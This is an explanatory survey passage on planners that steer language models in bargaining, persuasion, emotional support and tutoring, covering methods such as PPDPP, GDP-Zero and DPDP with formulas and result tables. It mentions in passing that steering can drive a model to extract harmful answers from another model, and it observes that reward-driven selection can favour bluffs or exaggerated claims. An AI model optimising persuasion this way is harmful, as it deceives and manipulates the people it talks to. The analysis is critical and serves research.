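Here e is the conversation so far, as vectors, and g(e) is the frozen model's internal summary of it. The planner π turns that summary into 64 numbers, and the matrix W expands them into the two prefix tokens. ‖ means the prefix goes in front of e. The frozen model f then gives a probability to every possible message, and ~ means the system draws one message according to those probabilities. Without steering, the formula is qₙ ~ f( · | e).

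An untrained planner would put two meaningless vectors in front of every conversation, so training begins with a step called *self-cloning*. Li and colleagues record conversations in which the model writes without steering. They then train π and W together to make those same messages as likely as possible with the prefix in place, by minimising:

L = − Σ log f( q | π(g(e)) W ‖ e )

The sum runs over all recorded messages q, each with the conversation e that came before it. Self-cloning gives the planner a starting point where the prefix does not degrade the model's English, but it does not make the model better at reaching its goals.

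The researchers then fix W, so that only the planner changes. They record 10,000 short conversations while adding random noise to the 64 numbers, and use reinforcement learning to train the planner towards numbers that lead to higher scores. The language model's weights never change, but in early trials, prefixes of more than two tokens could still make its writing worse.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Sotopia, a set of 450 social situations in which two language models play characters with their own goals and secrets. GPT-4 scored each conversation on seven measures, including whether the character reached its goal and kept the relationship intact. The researchers steered Llama 2, a small open model, and also ran GPT-4, then the strongest model on Sotopia, in the same role.

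| Model | Score with Llama 2 as partner | Score with Llama 3 as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unsteered | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
| Llama 2 after self-cloning | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama 2, steered | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The error bars are 68 per cent confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95 per cent intervals. Steering probably helped, since it raised the score by 0.35 with one partner and 0.48 with the other. The lead over GPT-4 is too small to mean anything, although matching GPT-4 with a much smaller model was a good result in 2024. The method can also steer a model that tries to get harmful answers from another model.

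Nobody knows what any particular set of 64 numbers means. In one Sotopia conversation about dividing shared property, steering changed the model's approach from insisting on an even split to negotiating more openly, but a reader could not have predicted that change from the numbers. Li and colleagues leave open whether the action vectors have a structure that people could interpret. Until somebody finds one, an auditor could not interpret a log of the planner's choices. The method also needs access to the language model's internals, so it does not work with models offered only as an online service.

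### How readable, complete and reviewable the choices are

| Source of the choices | Readable? | Complete? | Reviewable before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert lists (Deng and colleagues) | Yes, 5 to 11 labels with short instructions | No, they lack moves such as offering same-day collection | Yes, in minutes |
| Theory (Nozue and colleagues) | Yes, 31 labels with descriptions | More so, but the model rarely uses the additions | Yes, and a reviewer can delete "time pressure" |
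| Transcripts (Yang and colleagues) | Each rule is readable, but there may be thousands | As far as the transcripts and the language model allow | In principle, but the method does not require it |
| Unnamed vectors (Li and colleagues) | No | There is no list to leave anything out of, but two prefix tokens can steer the model only so far | Only by running the system and reading its text |

A complete list of strategies may matter less than the table suggests, because a language model can interpret the labels freely. Yang and colleagues tested several systems in simulated conversations where the goal was to obtain a donation, and replaced the usual persuasion strategies with bargaining strategies such as "propose a counter price" and "use comparatives". One system was a prompted model of the kind Nozue and colleagues used, which names a strategy and then writes the line. It obtained a donation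 in 68.0 per cent of conversations with the persuasion strategies and 75.5 per cent with the bargaining strategies. The difference could be chance, but the wrong list clearly did no harm. The success rate of PPDPP, whose trained planner cannot reinterpret its labels so freely, fell from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent.

A longer list can also be harder to choose from. When Yang and colleagues combined the bargaining and persuasion strategies, the same prompted model's success at bargaining fell from 31.5 to 19.5 per cent, although a simpler prompted model showed no such drop.

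The wrong-list result is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a system by approving its strategies. If a model can raise money for charity using labels written for bargaining over furniture, then approving those labels does little to determine what it will write.

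## Training a small planner by reinforcement learning

A planner needs to know when to use each strategy, which a strategy list does not specify. In PPDPP, the plug-in planner of Deng and colleagues, a small network learns this first by imitating people and then from the results of 1,000 practice conversations. Most later trained planners either use the same method or were designed to correct its flaws.

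The network is RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that processes text but does not generate it. It takes up to 512 tokens of the conversation as input and assigns a probability to each strategy on the list.

### Imitation, then practice

In the first stage, PPDPP learns from human dialogues with a strategy label on each turn: 3,090 for bargaining, 1,040 for emotional support and 909 for tutoring. Training minimises

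L = − average of log πθ(yₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the conversation so far, yₜ is the strategy that the person used next and θ stands for the planner's weights. The loss falls as the planner gives the human choice a higher probability. This teaches it what people usually did, whether or not it worked.

The second stage uses three copies of the same frozen ChatGPT. In one emotional support case, the first copy plays someone who fears losing their job after an email about cutting costs, and it opens by describing the situation. The planner picks a strategy, such as "question", and the second copy, playing the therapist, gets the matching instruction to ask for more detail. The first copy then answers without seeing the strategy. Both copies run at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give the same reply to the same prompt, so differences between two runs of the same case come mainly from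 the planner's choices.

After each exchange, the third copy acts as the judge model and classifies the conversation into one of four outcomes, which Deng and colleagues convert into numbers: the patient feels worse (−1.0), feels the same (−0.5), feels better (0.5), or the issue has been solved (1.0). The program samples ten of these judgments at a higher temperature, so that they can vary, and averages their values. If the average reaches 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the average becomes the reward. Otherwise, the reward for the turn is −0.1 and the conversation continues. The eighth turn is the last, and its average becomes the reward even if the conversation has failed.

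That threshold is lenient, because one "solved" and nine "feels better" verdicts average 0.55 and count as a success, even though "feels better" means the problem remains. Tutoring and bargaining have a threshold of 1.0, so all ten verdicts must be that the student translated the whole sentence correctly or, in bargaining, that the two sides reached a deal. The reward for a deal is the sale-to-list ratio.

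Averaging ten of the judge's verdicts is more reliable than using one. Deng and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. In emotional support, the score was 93.4 out of 100 with ten verdicts and 88.2 with one. The finer-grained reward from averaging also improved training. A bargaining planner trained on averaged verdicts reached a mean ratio of 0.338, compared with 0.262 for one trained on single verdicts. Averaging reduces random variation but does not correct a bias that all ten verdicts share.

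### Working out the credit for each turn

Suppose the conversation about the job has two unfinished turns. After the third, the judge returns six verdicts of "solved", three of "feels better" and one of "feels the same":

v = (6 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 10 = 0.70

This is above 0.5, so the conversation ends with a reward of 0.70. The planner made three choices on the way, and each gets credit for everything that followed it. This credit is called the *return*:

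Rₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With an illustrative discount of 0.9, the three returns are:

R₁ = −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.38

R₂ = −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.53

R₃ = 0.70

The planner's weights then change by policy gradient, the method that the 2018 negotiation bots used:

θ ← θ + α · Rₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the chosen strategy and α sets the size of the step. If the planner gave "question" a probability of 0.30 on the first turn, the update raises the score for "question" in proportion to (1 − 0.30) × 0.38, or 0.27. It lowers every other strategy's score in proportion to that strategy's probability. A negative return would reverse these changes.

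This is the standard form. Deng and colleagues print a minus sign in place of the plus, which taken literally would make successful strategies less likely. The minus is probably there because programmers write such updates as a loss for the software to minimise. The printed discount is also unusual because it counts back from the end of the conversation, which leaves the final reward at full value and shrinks the early penalties. R₁ would then be 0.70 − 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.53 instead of 0.38. The difference hardly mattered in the experiments, which used a discount of 0.999, because both versions then give about 0.50.

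Unlike the 2018 rule, this one does not subtract an average reward. All three returns in the example are positive, so the update makes all three choices more likely, even if the opening question wasted a turn. The planner can learn that the question was wasteful only over many conversations, as other openings lead to higher returns and therefore larger updates.

### Results on three tasks

Deng and colleagues compared PPDPP with six other systems. DialoGPT is an older dialogue model that they trained on the task. Plain prompting gives ChatGPT its role and goal but no strategy. Proactive has ChatGPT name a strategy from the list and then write the line, and ProCoT has it analyse the state of the conversation first. For Proactive and ProCoT, the table shows the versions that also use PPDPP's written instructions.

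The other two methods have no fixed list of strategies. Ask-an-Expert prompts another model with three questions at every turn: how the other party feels, why, and what to do next. In ICL-AIF, a coaching model reads a whole practice conversation and makes three suggestions, repeating this over five rounds.

| System | Bargaining: deals | Bargaining: ratio | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success |
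|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 32.4% | 0.201 | 75.4% | 49.6% |
| Plain prompting | 38.3% | 0.159 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Ask-an-Expert | 45.2% | 0.261 | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| Proactive | 56.9% | 0.268 | 78.5% | 56.6% |
| ProCoT | 55.3% | 0.306 | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| ICL-AIF | 36.2% | 0.188 | 80.8% | 61.1% |
| PPDPP | 61.2% | 0.338 | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| PPDPP, practice only | 62.2% | 0.335 | 83.8% | 82.3% |
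| PPDPP, imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 73.1% | 79.6% |

PPDPP beat all six on every measure in the table and needed the fewest turns. The margins varied widely by task. In tutoring, it succeeded in 95 of 113 test cases, compared with 78 for plain prompting. In emotional support, it succeeded in 110 of 130, compared with 105 for ICL-AIF, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tutoring is also the task where every other prompting method did worse than plain prompting. ChatGPT already taught Italian well, and asking it to pick a strategy first made it teach worse. The trained planner picked from the same five strategies and helped, so the problem was probably ChatGPT's choices more than the strategies themselves.

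The two bottom rows show the results of each training stage alone. Imitation alone did well in tutoring, where all the exercises have the same grammatical form, but did worse than plain prompting in emotional support. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of emotional problems, which need different sequences of strategies. Without imitation, performance fell by at most two percentage points on any task. The planner evidently learned most of what it needed from practice, so a developer without labelled dialogues could do nearly as well.

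Three annotators also compared conversations from PPDPP with those from three of the other systems. They preferred PPDPP overall in every pairing, though often narrowly. In bargaining, PPDPP won 27 per cent of its comparisons with ProCoT, lost 21 per cent and tied the rest. The annotators found Ask-an-Expert better at comforting people, because its expert model's advice was mostly to show empathy.

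### Better prices and fewer deals

In bargaining, reinforcement learning led the planner to close fewer deals but on better terms. After imitation alone, it closed a deal in 125 of 188 cases (66.5 per cent), at an average ratio of 0.228. After reinforcement learning, it closed 115 (61.2 per cent), at an average ratio of 0.338.

Because a failed negotiation counts as a ratio of 0, these averages understate how much the planner improved the price in completed deals. Dividing each average by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives the average for completed deals, which rose from 0.34 to 0.55. On the $150 mattress with a target of $135, that raises the discount from about $5 to about $8.

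Deng and colleagues expected the drop in deals, since a buyer who presses for a better price makes the seller less willing to agree. The reward depends directly on the price and only indirectly on agreement. A loss of ten deals in 188 could be chance, but the bot also made fewer deals after training on utility in the 2018 experiment.

This reward does not include the seller's interests. The planner receives a higher reward for a price that disappoints the seller than for a fair one, and training does not distinguish a good argument from a bluff if both lower the price. A developer who wanted a more agreeable buyer could raise the penalty for failure or add a fairness term, but would then have to accept higher prices.

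### What swapping the plug-in allows and costs

Only the small planner is trained, so a company can use one language model for several jobs and load a different planner for each. Training cannot damage the frozen model's English. The method also works with language models that are available only as an online service.

With the trained planner, the language model generates about as much text for each new conversation as it does with plain prompting. Ask-an-Expert requires about four times as much, and ICL-AIF about six times as much. The judge model is needed only during training.

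Most of the work is in training. Each practice turn requires one message from the generator, one from the user simulator and ten verdicts, so 1,000 conversations of up to eight turns require up to 96,000 outputs for one task. Before the planner is "plug-and-play" on a new task, somebody must do this training and also supply a strategy list, an instruction for each strategy, a description of the other party's role, and a set of verdicts with scores.

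It is less clear whether a planner trained with one language model would work with another. Deng and colleagues trained the planner separately with two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, as the generator, and training improved the results with both. This shows that the method works with different models, but not that a planner trained with one can be used with another. Vicuna and Llama 2 also got better prices than ChatGPT but closed fewer deals, apparently because ChatGPT compromised more readily. The language model sets the price, so replacing it changed the bargaining even though the list of strategies stayed the same.

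### Choosing from a shortlist

*DialogXpert* (Bin Abdur Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) criticises PPDPP for needing too much training data and for being short-sighted, because it picks a strategy in a single pass without looking at what might follow. The second criticism applies less to what PPDPP learns than to how it runs. Each return used in training covers the whole rest of the conversation, so the planner can learn to favour a strategy that helps only later. DPDP, a 2024 system, also looks ahead during the conversation by simulating continuations when its planner is unsure, but this takes many more calls to a language model.

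DialogXpert does not simulate continuations either. At each turn, a frozen model labels the other party's emotion, and then reads the conversation, the emotions so far and the strategy list, and names the four most suitable strategies. A small network scores the four by estimating the return from each, and the generator turns the chosen one into a sentence. The network learns by moving its estimate for a strategy towards

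y = r + γ · (highest estimate for any strategy at the next turn)

If an unfinished turn has a reward of −0.1 and the best strategy at the next turn has an estimated value of 0.70, the target is about 0.60. The network can therefore learn from single turns, which the program stores and reuses.

That uses data more thoroughly, but Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues still trained on 1,000 simulated conversations, the same number as PPDPP. Their method needs no labelled human dialogues, though PPDPP could nearly do without them too. Their method also needs extra calls to a language model at every turn to label the emotion and draw up the shortlist.

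The reported gains are large. With Vicuna as the language model, DialogXpert closed 94.2 per cent of deals at a ratio of 0.381 and succeeded in 96.5 per cent of emotional support cases. But Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues copied PPDPP's scores from its own paper and labelled them "Vicuna 13B", although PPDPP got them with ChatGPT. The comparison therefore mixes different language models, simulators and judges.

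The only comparison that ran both DialogXpert and PPDPP on Vicuna was a human evaluation of 20 emotional support conversations and 20 tutoring ones, and the gap was much smaller there. In emotional support, four annotators preferred DialogXpert in 51 per cent of comparisons and PPDPP in 41 per cent. In tutoring, the figures were 40 and 38 per cent.

Much of DialogXpert's success may come from the shortlist. In the main results, the system ignored the network's scores half the time and drew one of the four shortlisted strategies at random, though for tutoring the shortlist leaves out only one of the five strategies. Training the network does help. In a version using a larger model, Qwen 2.5, reinforcement learning raised the share of deals closed from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent and improved the price ratio from 0.295 to 0.439.

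Removing the emotion labels lowered that ratio to 0.316. In bargaining, the buyer uses emotion tracking to get a lower price from the seller, although Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues present it as a source of empathy.

### Learning from recorded conversations

He and colleagues raise a different objection, that ChatGPT is a poor stand-in for the variety of real users and that training a planner against it is slow and expensive. Their planner, LDPP, which replaces named strategies with blends of learned vectors, therefore learns only from recorded dialogues.

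ChatGPT scores each recorded turn, and two networks learn from the scores. One estimates the value V of the situation before a move, and the other estimates the value Q after it. The planner then learns to imitate the recorded moves, but gives each one a weight of

exp(τ · (Q − V))

where τ sets how selective the imitation is. With τ at 1, a move that raised the expected result by 0.5 has a weight of 1.65, and a move that lowered it by 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. The planner thus copies good moves more than bad ones, without ever trying a move of its own. It can't find out what would have happened if the speaker had done something that nobody in the records did.

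On ExTES, a larger collection of emotional support conversations, LDPP succeeded in 90.3 per cent of cases and PPDPP in 55.8 per cent. Without the weighted training, LDPP reached 62.3 per cent, about the same as its small language model without a planner. That stage also trains an adapter that converts the vectors into input for the language model, so some of the improvement may come from better wording rather than better choices of move.

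On PersuasionForGood, LDPP led PPDPP by only five points, 79.5 per cent to 74.5. The DialogXpert comparison gives the same score for LDPP but 46.3 per cent for PPDPP. A planner's apparent advantage over PPDPP can therefore depend heavily on which paper's PPDPP score is used.

### Practising against harder users

Other researchers kept the simulated users but made them more varied or more resistant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, tested PPDPP on 300 simulated people with different personalities, decision-making styles and ways of resisting persuasion. In bargaining, PPDPP closed 78 per cent of deals with one type of decision-maker, 25 points more than plain prompting, but 37 per cent with another, only four points more. Their planner, TRIP, trains with 40 different simulated users instead of one. Its input also includes a language model's guess at what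 the other person wants and will do next. TRIP keeps the named strategies and the frozen generator, so it changes the planner's training more than its design.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, go further and train the simulated user as well. Their method, MASP, describes the user's state in words, as beliefs, desires and intentions, with numbers for receptivity, confidence and mood. It converts the state into a vector and measures how far each exchange moves it from where the user began (0) towards a target (1), such as a receptive person who intends to donate. The system and the user then train in turns with opposing rewards:

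system's reward = progress − error in guessing the user's state

user's reward = − progress + rationality

Each reward term has a weight. With both weights at 1, if a message moves the user from 0.20 to 0.35, the system gains 0.15 for progress and the user loses 0.15. Under these terms alone, the user would do best by refusing everything, so a judge model also scores each reply as rational (1), neutral (0) or irrational (−1). A user that rejects a good argument for no reason then loses more from the judge's score than it would have lost by being persuaded.

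In persuasion with a four-billion-parameter model, MASP succeeded with 85.9 per cent of compliant users and 78.8 per cent of difficult ones. A baseline that trained only a planner succeeded with 67.7 and 61.6 per cent. MASP's success rate was therefore about seven points lower with difficult users, and the baseline's about six. In bargaining, the drop was seven points for MASP and twelve for the baseline. These results support MASP as a stronger method overall, but they give weaker support to the idea that training against a resisting user makes a system less sensitive to resistance.

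### Training the words as well

Ma and colleagues think PPDPP's actions are too coarse, so their system, CSTPO, trains the strategy and the wording together. PPDPP also gets only one ending per conversation, which doesn't show whether a particular choice, such as the opening question, helped or was wasted. CSTPO saves the state of the simulated user at some turns, then returns to it and tries different strategies with several wordings of each. Two strategies with two wordings each give four endings from the same starting point, only three of which need extra simulation.

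Suppose the expected result before the turn was 0.50, and the two wordings of the chosen strategy led to results of 0.80 and 0.40. Their average is 0.60, so the choice of strategy gets a credit of 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10. If the system also expected 0.60 after choosing the strategy, the first wording gets a credit of 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20. The program uses the strategy's credit to adjust the part of the output that names the strategy, and the wording's credit to adjust the sentence.

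The comparison works only if the simulated user reacts consistently. Ma and colleagues built one that keeps a record of its beliefs, desires and intentions and changes them only when a message tries to influence it. A question or a friendly remark can affect its mood but not its intentions. CSTPO trained on 200 starting situations per task. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, it performed about as well as planners that used GPT-5.5.

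This means giving up the frozen generator, so a company would have to train and run its own language model for the job and could not simply load another planner into a commercial service. CSTPO still writes down a named strategy before each sentence. MASP's language model instead writes the reply directly from the conversation and a guess about what the user believes and wants, so a log could record that guess but not which strategy the system chose in response.

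## Searching ahead over possible conversations

A trained planner such as PPDPP picks its next strategy in a single pass over the conversation. Tree search tries out strategies and possible replies before choosing a strategy, much as a chess program does with moves.

Yu and colleagues first tried to train a planner on PersuasionForGood. Their best planners predicted the human persuader's next strategy only 18 to 25 per cent of the time. Even a planner that only had to predict whether the persuader would ask for a donation was right just 74 per cent of the time. Different people choose different strategies at the same point in a conversation, so the transcripts do not contain a single right answer to imitate.

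GDP-Zero, the search planner by Yu and colleagues, involves no training. It needs a list of strategies, a set of prompts with one example conversation, and a frozen model, which was ChatGPT as of April 2023. The list has seven strategies: logical, emotion and credibility appeals, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting and "other". Yu and colleagues left out "self-modeling" and "personal story" as unsuitable for a chatbot.

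### One model in four roles

GDP-Zero uses ChatGPT for four jobs, with a different prompt for each.

ChatGPT generates the persuader's line from a description of the chosen strategy, such as "The Persuader uses an emotion appeal to convince the Persuadee". It also simulates the user, writing the potential donor's reply and labeling it with one of five reactions, from "no donation" to "donate".

Its third job is to suggest strategies. The program asks ChatGPT 15 times which strategy should come next, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. It counts the answers for each of the seven strategies, adds one to each count so that none is zero, and turns the counts into probabilities called the *prior*. If nine of the 15 answers are "credibility appeal", that strategy's prior is (9 + 1) / (15 + 7), or 0.45. A strategy that ChatGPT never suggested gets 1/22, or about 0.05.

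The fourth job is to estimate how well the conversation is going. The program adds the question "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" and samples the donor's reaction ten times. A donation counts as 1, a positive reaction as 0.5, a neutral one as 0, a negative one as −0.5 and a refusal as −1. Two donations, five positive reactions and three neutral ones would give a value of (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.45.

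### Growing the tree

The method that combines these jobs is Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play the board game Go. The root of the tree is the real conversation so far. Each branch from it is a strategy that the system could use next, and further branches follow from those. Every simulation has four stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the most promising strategy until it reaches a point that it has not examined before. ChatGPT writes both sides of the conversation along the way.
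2. *Expansion.* At the new point, ChatGPT supplies the prior for the strategies that could come next.
3. *Evaluation.* ChatGPT estimates the value of the conversation at that point.
4. *Backpropagation.* The program uses the new value to update every strategy on the path that led there.

The update keeps a running average. Q is a strategy's average value, N is the number of visits including the new one, and v is the new value:

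Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

If a strategy has an average of 0.40 after three visits and the fourth returns 0.80, the new average is 0.40 + (0.80 − 0.40) / 4 = 0.50. After the simulations, the program uses the strategy it visited most often from the root.

Each simulation adds at most one new point to the tree, so the ten that Yu and colleagues used in live chats cannot cover much when every turn has seven options.

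The researchers' published code, *GDP-Zero*, ends a branch when the simulated donor agrees to donate but not when they refuse, so the search can keep testing appeals on a donor who has already said no.

### The selection rule

At each step of the selection stage, the program has to balance strategies that have done well against those that it has hardly tried. It chooses the strategy a with the highest score:

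U(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited strategy a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits a strategy more often.

The formula in the main text of Yu and colleagues' paper leaves out P(a), which would make a large difference. Suppose c is 1 and three strategies have had eight visits between them:

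| Strategy | Average value | Visits | Prior | Score without prior | Score with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.44 |

Without the prior, the third strategy scores highest because its bonus of √8 / 2 = 1.41 outweighs its low average. With the prior, that bonus shrinks to 0.14 and the first strategy scores highest, at 0.5 + 0.6 × √8 / 5 = 0.84.

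The published code includes the prior, so its omission from the paper is evidently a mistake. The search therefore starts with the strategies ChatGPT tends to suggest and departs from them only when others do better in the simulations. With few simulations, it may never try a strategy that ChatGPT rarely suggests.

### Why the tree stores strategies and not sentences

The same credibility appeal can lead to many different conversations, because ChatGPT can word it in many ways and the donor can answer each wording in many ways. In Go, the same move from the same position always leads to the same board.

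A *closed-loop* search stores only one simulated exchange at each point in the tree, even though the donor could have replied differently. Suppose the search tries a credibility appeal, and the simulated donor happens to react angrily to a harmless fact about the charity. Every continuation from that point then starts with an angry donor, so the search gives the appeal a low value because of one unlikely reply.

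GDP-Zero uses an *open-loop* search, in which each point in the tree represents only a sequence of strategies, such as "greeting, credibility appeal, emotion appeal". The program keeps up to three simulated versions of the conversation for each sequence. When the search passes through a point, it generates a new version if there are fewer than three and otherwise picks one at random. The average value of a strategy then reflects several possible replies, so one odd reply affects it less.

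The drawback is that the tree does not separate the donor's possible reactions. A person might plan to ask for money if the donor seems interested and to cite the charity's record if not. GDP-Zero averages over both reactions, so it cannot form such a plan. It partly compensates by running a new search after each real reply.

To test the design, Yu and colleagues removed parts of it and had ChatGPT judge each version's replies against what the human persuader had written at the same point. They ran the system on ChatGPT and on Codex, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the system's reply to the human one.

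| Version | Codex | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 38.1% | 87.2% |
| GDP-Zero | 45.5% | 91.1% |
| GDP-Zero with closed-loop search | 39.2% | 88.1% |
| GDP-Zero without response selection | 40.8% | 91.0% |

With both models, closed-loop search was only about one point better than no search. Nearly all the benefit of searching depended on storing strategies instead of sentences.

### Choosing the sentence as well

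*Response selection*, the part missing from the last row, determines which sentence the system sends. By the end of the search, ChatGPT has already written one or more lines for the winning strategy. The program sends the line with the highest average value across the simulations that passed through it, rather than generating a new one. If three versions of a credibility appeal averaged 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, the program would send the third.

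The search thus optimises the wording as well as the strategy. A log of strategies would list all three lines as "credibility appeal" and omit the reason for sending the third, which is only that the simulated donor became more willing to give. The score does not depend on whether the line is true or whether it carries out the strategy, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated lines may not carry it out. If an exaggerated claim about the charity raised the simulated donor's willingness most, response selection would favour it.

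The gain from response selection was nearly five points with Codex and close to zero with ChatGPT, perhaps because ChatGPT's alternative lines were all about equally persuasive. The averages are also noisy because each line may have had only one or two visits, so the top line may have scored highest by chance.

A strategy that the developers removed, "self-modeling", can also reappear in the wording. In the example conversation in GDP-Zero's prompts, a human persuader says "I usually donate", which is the kind of claim "self-modeling" covers, but the line is labeled "emotion appeal". In a sample conversation with the system, the chatbot asks about the charity and describes it as a cause "that I am passionate about".

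A developer can easily remove a strategy from the search without retraining anything. The published code has a list of permitted strategies for each turn, which it uses to make the first message a greeting. If a developer took "emotion appeal" off that list, the planner could no longer choose it in real or simulated turns.

### What more simulations achieved

For the main test, Yu and colleagues took 154 turns from 20 PersuasionForGood dialogues. For each turn, they used ChatGPT to judge whether a reply produced with the search or one produced without it would do more to persuade the person to donate.

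| Simulations | Time per reply | Preferred to ChatGPT without search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.65% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.86% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.24% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.32% |

The search made no detectable difference with five or ten simulations, but it probably did with 50, at least in the judge's opinion. The code's documentation reports 91 wins, 61 losses and two draws for one run with 50 simulations. That result would be unlikely by chance if the turns were independent, but many came from the same conversations. Each reply with 50 simulations took over 12 minutes.

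Another change worked almost as well and took no extra time. In the runs above, untried strategies started with a value of 0. Raising this to 0.25 made the search more likely to try them and increased the result for ten simulations to 57.79 per cent. A plausible explanation is that, with a starting value of 0, the search tended to stay with the first strategy that returned a positive value. Raising the starting value further to 0.5 gave only 53.03 per cent. Yu and colleagues tried these settings on the same 154 turns, so some of the improvement at 0.25 may be luck.

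When Yu and colleagues gave the judge two identical replies, it chose the first 95 per cent of the time, so they randomised the order in every comparison. The judge also tended to prefer longer replies, with a correlation of 0.29 between length and preference. Some of the wins may therefore come from length, though this preference is not necessarily a fault, since a well-argued appeal may take more words.

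GDP-Zero seemed to help most with reluctant people. At the 0.25 setting, the judge preferred its reply in 70.59 per cent of turns after a negative reaction, compared with 59.26 per cent after a positive one. Yu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps the system cover all of a person's concerns. The samples are small, and the two percentages could come from as few as 17 and 27 turns.

All of these results come from using a language model to evaluate single replies, but crowdworkers who chatted with GDP-Zero also found it more convincing than ChatGPT without the search.

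### Searching only when the planner is unsure

GDP-Zero searches as much on an easy turn as on a hard one. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPDP, a planner designed to reserve search for the hard turns. The idea comes from the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one.

The fast part is a trained planner built on RoBERTa-large, like PPDPP. The system calculates the gap between the probabilities of the planner's top two strategies. If the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.15, the gap is 0.47 and the system uses the top strategy immediately. If they are 0.31 and 0.28, the gap is 0.03 and the system starts a search like GDP-Zero's.

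The developer decides roughly how often to search, and the program calculates the threshold from the gaps so far. To search on a quarter of turns, it uses the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the gaps fall below. This setting led to a search on 21.9 per cent of turns in emotional support and 22.3 per cent in bargaining. In simulation, a turn without a search takes three calls to the language model, and a turn with one can take 30.

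A narrow gap can mean that two strategies are equally good, rather than that the choice is difficult. He and colleagues point out that someone facing a job crisis may benefit equally from suggestions and from empathy. If the planner gives these similar probabilities, the system runs a computationally heavy search over a choice that hardly matters. If the planner gives a poor strategy a much higher probability than the others, the search never starts.

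### Training the fast planner

DPDP's planner learns in two stages. In the first, ChatGPT scores each turn of the human dialogues, and the planner learns by minimising

L = − Σ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the planner gave to the strategy the person chose, and Q̂ is the return from those scores. PPDPP's first stage imitates every human choice equally. Here, a choice with a return of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a return of 0.2, and a negative return teaches the planner to avoid the choice. A second output of the same network learns to predict the return.

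In the second stage, the system practises with a simulated user, and the search picks every strategy. The planner then learns from the difference between the return that followed a strategy and the return the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.3 and the return was 0.7, the difference of 0.4 makes that strategy more likely in future.

The planner also supplies the priors for the search, in place of ChatGPT's 15 suggestions. The search improves the planner, which then guides later searches better. The Go program AlphaZero learned in much the same way. This stage took between 3 and 15.5 hours per task.

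Better priors made a large difference in tutoring. Searching on every turn succeeded in 97.3 per cent of cases with priors from the fully trained planner, 77.0 per cent with equal priors for all strategies, and 75.2 per cent with ChatGPT's suggestions, well below PPDPP's result without any search. In emotional support, the results were all between 97.7 and 99.2 per cent. According to He and colleagues, a student's last answer, unlike a distressed person's message, usually calls for one particular response, which the search has trouble finding without guidance.

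### More deals at worse prices

Even without the search, DPDP's planner succeeded in 90.0 per cent of emotional support cases and 94.7 per cent of tutoring cases, compared with 84.6 and 84.1 per cent for PPDPP. It also beat PPDPP when trained with any one of its training stages alone. Annotators who read 50 of the emotional support conversations preferred DPDP's planner overall, mostly because it gave more practical advice where PPDPP offered empathy.

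Searching on every turn raised the success rate in emotional support to 99.2 per cent, though He and colleagues concede that the resulting conversations were unrealistically short. No mixture of planner and search did as well. The result the paper reports for the combined system actually comes from searching on every turn.

In tutoring, the best mixture used the search on half the turns and succeeded in 98.2 per cent of cases. The success rate was slightly lower with more searching. He et al. call this "overthinking", but the difference is only one student in 113.

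Bargaining shows a much clearer trade-off. The fourth column of the table leaves out failed negotiations.

| Turns with a search | Deals | Price ratio | Ratio in completed deals | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.411 | 0.55 | 5.03 |
| 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.310 | 0.37 | 3.69 |
| 51.4% | 94.7% | 0.312 | 0.33 | 2.77 |
| 60.3% | 96.8% | 0.286 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| All | 97.3% | 0.273 | 0.28 | 2.78 |

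On the $150 mattress with a target of $135, the trained planner's completed deals would average a discount of about $8, and the search's about $4. The search closed 183 of 188 deals, and the planner closed 140.

He and colleagues suggest that the search compromises because it ends a simulated conversation as soon as the result passes a fixed threshold, which a mediocre deal can do if the seller accepts it at once. The planner, by contrast, learned from returns that were higher for better prices. If this explanation is right, a stricter threshold should lead to better prices but fewer deals.

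A developer can trade off agreement against price by changing the share of turns on which the system searches. This control is indirect because the setting determines when the system searches and doesn't directly specify how hard it should bargain.

### Learning during the search

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use no trained planner in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*. Their method, NRPA-GD, learns during the search which strategies to use.

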